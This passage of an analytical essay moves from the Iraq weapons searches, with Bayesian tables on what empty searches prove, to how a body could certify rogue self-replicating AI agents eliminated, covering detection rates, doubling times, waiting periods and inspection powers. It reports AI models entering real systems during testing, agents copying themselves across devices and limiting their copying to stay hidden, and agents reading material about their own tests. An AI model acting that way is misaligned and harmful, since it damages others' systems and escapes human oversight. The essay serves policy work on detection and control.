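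The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* concluded that Iraq had probably produced thousands of litres more anthrax than it declared. A former worker in the programme said that about 550 kilograms of growth media that Iraq had reported as lost had been used to make the anthrax. According to The Washington Times (2005), Rihab Taha, the scientist who ran Al Hakam, told interrogators that her staff took some of the anthrax from Al Hakam in April 1991, stored it in a bungalow near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and later chemically deactivated it and dumped it on land surrounded by barracks of the Special Republican Guard.

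UNMOVIC was therefore apparently right that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared, that it had moved anthrax away from Al Hakam, and that the official account of the anthrax's destruction was false, but very probably wrong that the anthrax still existed.

Taha's staff concealed the dumping mainly because they were afraid to tell the regime what they had left within sight of a palace. The Survey Group did not establish how many of their superiors knew, so Iraq's leaders may have been unable to give a full account even if they had wanted to. The Survey Group thought this deception made it impossible for the UN to accept Iraq's account of its biological programme.

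Saddam Hussein had reasons to leave it unclear whether he had weapons. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of the final report on his aims, he wanted to end the sanctions while keeping the scientific knowledge to rebuild his weapons later. He saw Iran as the main threat and believed that chemical weapons had stopped its offensives in the 1980s. He also wanted to look strong to enemies at home and abroad. Proving beyond doubt that he had no such weapons would have helped end the sanctions, but it would also have shown Iran that he was weaker than he seemed. This explanation is plausible, but it depends heavily on interviews with prisoners who feared prosecution and with Saddam himself, who cared how history would see him.

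Even the Survey Group, which searched while an occupying army controlled the country and its officials, could not rule out hidden weapons. It judged the chance that Iraq had kept any undeclared anthrax until 2003 to be "very small", but it never found evidence that all of it was gone. The Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation into the war, notes that Duelfer still allowed for a small possibility of remaining weapons and that searchers would keep following up reports.

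### How much an empty search should count

The vets' formula for freedom from disease can also give the probability that hidden weapons remain after a search finds nothing. This depends on P, the probability assigned before the search that the weapons exist, and on the chance that the search would have found them. The table shows the result for three values of P.

| Probability before the search | If the search had a 90% chance of finding weapons | 50% chance | 10% chance |
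|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29% | 67% | 78% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 47% |
| 20% | 2% | 11% | 18% |

The two sides in 2003 could therefore reason correctly from the same empty searches and still disagree. Someone who began 80% sure that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought it was very good at hiding things, should barely have changed their mind, while someone who thought the inspectors would probably have found any stockpile should have become much less sure that one existed.

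Empty searches should not have made anyone more confident that the weapons existed. If there is nothing to find, a search is certain to find nothing, so an empty result can only lower the probability that weapons exist or leave it where it was. It does make it more likely that any weapons that exist are well hidden. Suppose that an analyst gives a 20% chance to no weapons, 40% to badly hidden weapons that a search would find nine times in ten, and 40% to well-hidden weapons that it would find one time in ten. After an empty search, these become 33%, 7% and 60%. The chance that weapons exist falls from 80% to 67%, while the chance that they are well hidden if they exist rises from 50% to 90%.

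Repeated searches help only if each has a new chance of finding something. If each of UNMOVIC's 550 inspections had an independent 1% chance of finding a hidden stockpile, there would be only a 0.4% chance that they all missed it. But only 44 of the 350 sites inspected were new to inspectors, and a government was unlikely to hide weapons at sites that inspectors already knew. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

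Iraq had also learned from earlier inspections. In the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), Duelfer recalls an Iraqi minister asking in 1994 why Americans always attacked buildings. Iraqis had noticed this, so they moved important equipment out of buildings and dispersed it. Where the Survey Group reported finding no evidence, Duelfer thought it might be more accurate to say "we recognized no evidence".

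Searches at places that an informant has named are more useful, because they also test the informant. Claims about mobile laboratories became less credible when inspectors followed them up and found food-testing equipment. The Niger allegation also became less credible once the IAEA had examined the documents. Much of the case for a high P came from intelligence like this, so each claim that failed was a reason to lower P itself as well as to apply the formula.

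How strongly gaps in the records suggest hidden weapons also depends on how often a country without weapons would leave similar gaps. Suppose that a country hiding weapons would leave gaps like Iraq's 90% of the time, and one without weapons 30% of the time. Finding such gaps would then raise the probability of hidden weapons from 50% to 75%. But if secretive habits, frightened officials and missing paperwork meant that a country without weapons would leave such gaps 80% of the time, the probability would rise only to 53%. The Survey Group's findings suggest that Iraq was much closer to the second case.

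### South Africa's uranium

South Africa shows that a country can destroy weapons in secret and still convince inspectors. It had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them only in 1993. No inspectors had watched the dismantling, and South Africa had destroyed the bomb designs.

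South Africa had kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, so the IAEA could measure it and compare the amount with the operating records of the plant that had made it. Inspectors could go wherever they asked and interview the people who had run the programme. They found nothing to suggest that South Africa had held any uranium back. Iraq's anthrax was in the ground, so inspectors could not measure it in the same way, and they could not answer many of their questions.

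Motive also mattered. In January 2003, Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had decided on its own to give up its bombs and welcomed inspections as a way to build confidence. Iraq eventually let inspectors in, but Blix told the Council that access was not enough without evidence of what had happened to the weapons.

### Syria's undeclared bombs

In Syria, gaps like Iraq's did conceal weapons. The country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation then destroyed. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and that in 2023 the organisation still could not consider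 it accurate and complete.

Inspectors got an answer only after rebels overthrew Syrian President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government gave them documents, witnesses and access to sites they had been unable to enter. In May 2026 an OPCW team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions. According to UN News' *Syria*, they included rockets of the type used in the Ghouta attack. In June the government added the munitions, a production facility and two storage facilities to the declaration it had inherited. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

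Iraq's records in 2002 and Syria's in 2023 would have looked much the same to an outsider. Both showed a history of chemical attacks, a false or incomplete declaration, and quantities that did not add up. Iraq had almost certainly destroyed its weapons and Syria still had some, but inspectors could tell the two cases apart only after the governments that had hidden the truth were gone.

The Syrian search is not over. Syria regained its full rights in the OPCW on 9 July, five years after losing them over its air force's use of sarin and chlorine. But its foreign minister said in October that land mines, damaged sites and missing records were slowing the work, and that the full scope of Assad's programme was still unknown. France had warned in June that the discoveries were only beginning to reveal that scope, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

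On 24 November 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the convention's member states that her staff and the Syrian government had agreed to speed up the work. She said that in early November a team had identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to an Arabic-language report by SANA, the Syrian state news agency.

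## Who could declare rogue AI eliminated, and by what standard?

The OPCW can keep pressing Syria for answers because Syria joined a treaty that obliges it to declare its chemical weapons and admit inspectors. No treaty gives anyone similar powers over rogue AI, and no organisation has the job of deciding whether it is gone. A body that took on the job would first have to choose how much to claim, because showing that one escaped agent is gone takes far less evidence than showing that none exist anywhere.

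### Five claims, from narrow to broad

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| One named incident is over | A check of every machine and account the agents reached, and an outside review of the logs | The developer and the victims |
| One lineage is gone | A mark that all its copies inherit, detectors that recognise the mark, and a long enough silence | Security and model companies, in part |
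| No rogue agents on the systems of cooperating providers | Inspection of every server and account, using a test with a measured detection rate | The providers |
| Fewer than a stated number worldwide | Checks on a random sample of the world's devices | Nobody at present |
| None anywhere | Thorough searches in every country, and an account of every saved copy | Nobody |

Anthropic's accidental break-ins show what closing an incident would involve. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company had told Claude the tests were simulated, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Investigators would have to list every outside system the models reached and check each one for stolen passwords that still worked and programs that could restart an agent. Anthropic has searched its own transcripts, but it has an interest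 in the result. The organisations whose systems Claude entered have their own logs, which would be a useful check because Anthropic does not control them.

A lineage is an agent and all the copies descended from it. The easiest lineage to certify as eliminated would be one running on stolen weights of an unreleased model, because any copy outside the developer's computers would be illicit. With an open-weight model, investigators would have to distinguish the rogue copies from identical lawful ones. Text-file agents like those in *personality self replicators* are harder still, because a lineage could presumably move to another company's model after losing access to the first.

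When a group of providers cooperates, the result depends heavily on the provider with the weakest test. Suppose nine cloud companies hold 70% of the group's servers and use a test that finds 95% of agents, while a tenth holds the other 30% and uses a test that finds only 20%. The chance of finding a single agent placed at random is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 73%. If agents tend to end up where the test is weak, the chance falls towards 20%. A certificate for the group should therefore give each company's detection rate, not just an average.

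A cloud company can declare its own servers free of rogue AI, and a group of companies can do the same for servers they inspect under common rules, but nobody can do so for the open internet. These limits correspond to the three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government that sorts uses of AI agents by who can govern them. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may operate on the open internet, where there is no central authority. The report also describes some risks that no existing actor is responsible for.

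To claim that fewer than 10,000 devices worldwide run a rogue agent, investigators would need about six million random checks, even with a perfect test. Officials would also have to explain that as many as 9,999 agents could still be running.

A claim that no rogue AI exists anywhere would have to account for saved copies. Since nobody could list them all, a certifying body might leave them out and certify only that no rogue agent is active. The WHO similarly declared smallpox eradicated while laboratories still held stocks of the virus.

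### Does a waiting period transfer?

Smallpox and polio commissions relied on a fixed period without cases. Whether that would work for rogue AI depends on how fast the agents copy themselves.

*Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* (Tom's Guide) quotes Anthropic as expecting a replicator on cheap hardware to have "a doubling time of days". Tom's Hardware reports the company's estimate that a 26-billion-parameter model on a streaming box would take 71 to 150 hours to set up a new host. If each copy needed only one machine and did nothing but set up the next, the population would double every three to six days. If the model had to be spread over fifteen boxes, as in Anthropic's experiment, and each took that long to prepare, doubling would take six weeks to three months.

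A population that starts with one agent and doubles every five days goes through 20 doublings in 100 days, which brings it to about a million. To see how much a silence means, let D be the doubling time in days, t the length of the silence, and h the chance that somebody notices a given agent on a given day. Then

expected sightings = h × (D / ln 2) × (2^(t/D) − 1)

and the chance of no sightings at all is e^(−expected sightings). If an agent has a 1% chance per month of attracting notice, h is about 0.00034. With a five-day doubling time, defenders should expect about 2,500 sightings in 100 days, so a complete silence would rule out such a population.

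The table gives the length of silence after which there would have been a 95% chance of at least one sighting. The last column is for agents that are a hundred times harder to notice.

| The population doubles | Agents after 100 days | Silence needed, 1% chance per agent per month | Silence needed, 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 days | About 1 million | 52 days | 85 days |
| Every 60 days | 3 | 13 months | 26 months |
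| Every 180 days | 1 or 2 | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| Never | 1 | 24 years | About 2,500 years |

Making the agents a hundred times harder to notice adds only 33 days to the wait for the fastest population, because it grows a hundredfold in that time, but makes the wait a hundred times longer for an agent that does not copy itself. A few months without a detection are therefore strong evidence against a population that doubles every few days, weak evidence against one that doubles every two months or more slowly, and almost no evidence against one that has stopped copying.

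The smallpox rule required two years without a case, long enough for at least 35 successive infections. The equivalent wait for AI agents that copy themselves every five days would be 175 days, which would be ample for the fast-growing population in the table. But the smallpox virus had to infect someone new within weeks or die out, whereas an agent on a neglected server could run for years without making a copy. A waiting period could therefore support a finding that no fast-growing population has been spreading since a certain date, but not a finding that no agents remain.

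The calculation assumes that growth is smooth and that the chance of noticing an agent stays constant. Real populations might run short of suitable machines, and an operator could limit copying to stay hidden, which would move the population to a lower row of the table. Days count toward the wait only if the detectors are working, and the last days count most because the population would be largest then. If decoys failed for the last ten days of a 52-day wait, the chance that a fast-growing population had gone unnoticed would rise from under 5% to about 44%.

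### What a certifying body would need

Developers whose models might be loose should not decide whether rogue AI has been eliminated, and neither should the people running the clean-up, who would be judging their own work. The people interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thought that companies' dramatic stories of systems "going rogue" could serve commercial purposes, and that their safety disclosures needed the same scrutiny as any interested party's statements. Bollinger and colleagues consider steady funding from outside the industry the most useful single step.

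Independent judges would be hard to find because many of the people who understand these systems work for the companies that make them. The WHO recruited doubters to judge Indonesia, and the equivalent for rogue AI might be engineers from internet providers, hospitals or banks, whose own systems would suffer if rogue AI were wrongly declared eliminated.

The body would also need records that outsiders have no right to see. Bollinger and colleagues list cloud logs, billing records, network traffic data and model companies' internal request records. They recommend compulsory incident reports, like those in aviation and nuclear safety, and audit rights for trusted third parties. The UK AI Security Institute already tests some companies' models before release, but only because the companies agree. Inspectors should also be able to plant harmless test agents without warning a provider's staff,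 since a team that expects a test will probably do better than usual.

People could not read so many records unaided. Bollinger and colleagues propose that AI systems read them first and that human analysts judge what the systems flag. This is reasonable, but METR's AI analysts made errors in the Hugging Face investigation. If the model reading the records came from the company under inspection, the inspectors would need to repeat part of the work with another company's model and check a sample by hand.

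The body should publish its criteria before seeing any evidence: what counts as a rogue agent, how many it is trying to rule out, how good the detectors must be, and how long it must wait before declaring them gone. It could publish the thresholds and measured detection rates but keep the decoys' locations and its detection signatures confidential, because agents might read them, as OpenAI's agents read the paper on their hacking test.

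Each provider and each country would then submit a dossier. The WHO asked more of high-risk countries than of others. A similar approach would require full reports and visits where there are many servers with powerful graphics processors, and a signed statement elsewhere. Inspectors would choose which servers to examine. A dossier that reports no rogue AI could mean that nobody in the country is able to look for it. One specialist in the Arcadia study said that even the teams that detect faked videos are "hanging on by a thread". Countries should therefore have to show that their detection works, for example by reporting how many planted agents and ordinary intrusions they found, much as polio programmes count cases of paralysis from other causes.

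Commission members who disagree with a finding should have to explain why in writing. The six members of the smallpox commission who did not reply about China left no record of whether they agreed. Bollinger and colleagues recommend two techniques developed by the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer, in which analysts list the assumptions behind a conclusion and test the evidence against rival explanations. A commission could publish its list of assumptions with its finding, so that if an agent later turned up, people could see which assumption had failed.

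The body would need the power to withdraw a finding, and rules for when to use it. If a new rogue agent appeared, the certificate would have been wrong if the agent descended from a lineage the body had certified as gone, but only out of date if somebody had just released it. Genetic analysis made this distinction for polio, showing that the virus in Borno in 2016 had been there for years, whereas the virus that later reached southern Africa came from Pakistan. Telling the two cases apart could be difficult when all the copies of an agent use the same open-weight model, and the body would have to suspend its finding until it knew.

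Finally, a certificate should expire, say after a year, unless the body has repeated the searches. In 43 runs of *Intelligence Rising*, a simulation exercise about AI competition, early attention to AI safety was vulnerable to complacency once policymakers had taken their first steps (Gruetzemacher and others, cited in Bollinger and colleagues).

### What exists so far

The closest proposal is the monitoring body that Bollinger and colleagues describe. It would be a federation of separate institutions working to shared standards, with no single country in charge, and it would rely mainly on publicly available information. Government AI safety institutes would act as go-betweens for companies' private records, and philanthropic money could pay for a start now.

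This body would provide early warning, which is a different task from certifying absence. One confirmed agent is enough to justify an alarm, but a certificate of absence requires detectors with a measured failure rate. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. If this body were set up, a different one should do the certifying, because the monitors would otherwise be judging their own work.

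In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI (ANI, September 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*). With enough access, such evaluators could check whether an incident at either company was over, or search for agents running on stolen keys. They would learn little about agents that run open-weight models on other people's machines.

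The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, commits companies to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. An auditor's report on Google's servers might supply part of a certification dossier, but Amazon and Microsoft, the largest cloud companies, are not among the six. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could stop cooperating with its auditors.

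The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. By contrast, at their first official talks on AI, held in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

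Much about the channel is still undecided. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. The choice matters for detecting hidden populations, because an agent that spread quietly and damaged nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end".

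When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Even a well-designed channel between the two governments would only pass on reports of incidents. Silence might mean that nothing had happened, that nobody had noticed an incident, or that a government had decided not to report one.

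### Arguments against certifying at all

Governments and companies would press for an early declaration, because it would calm the public and save money. Published criteria help a commission resist this pressure, although it can rewrite them, as the polio commission did in 2022. A commission could also issue a limited finding, such as that no fast-growing population has been active since a given date. Officials could announce this without ending the search, which was the danger when biologists declared species extinct too soon.

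Secrecy is harder to deal with. A government may run its own agents on other people's computers, and inspectors who found one might not be able to tell it from an agent with no operator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites a report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. It also describes a US Commerce Department order to cut off all foreign nationals from the company's two newest models. An order like that could shut foreign inspectors out of the laboratories they were supposed to check. The certifying body could openly exclude military and intelligence networks from its findings, but an agent could spread from those networks into certified ones.

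Privacy is a strong objection to searching household devices and to letting inspectors read the requests that customers send to a model. It is a much weaker objection to a provider checking its own servers and reporting only the results. Companies could also compare encrypted lists of suspicious accounts without revealing their other customers. Privacy is another reason to prefer narrow claims, since worldwide claims would require the most intrusive searches.

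New releases can make a finding that no rogue agents are active out of date. Suppose that somebody releases a fast-copying agent twice a year, and defenders take 50 days to notice each one and another 30 to remove it. A rogue population would then be active for 160 days a year, or about 44% of the time, even if every clean-up succeeded. A certificate that no rogue agents were active would be wrong on those days, but a certificate that one of the earlier lineages was gone could stay correct throughout.

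Anthropic's advice to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay" implies that elimination may never be a realistic goal. According to Tom's Guide, the company also said that such a system would have no central point where it could be shut down, and recommended making computers harder to infect. On this view, money for certification would be better spent on defences. But defenders need working detectors even if they can only keep the number of agents low, and a certifying body would test those detectors. A hospital could use the body's narrow findings to decide when to reconnect its machines after an outbreak, and a business could use them to choose a cloud company. A worldwide declaration would probably not change what any defender does, since a new agent could appear the next day.
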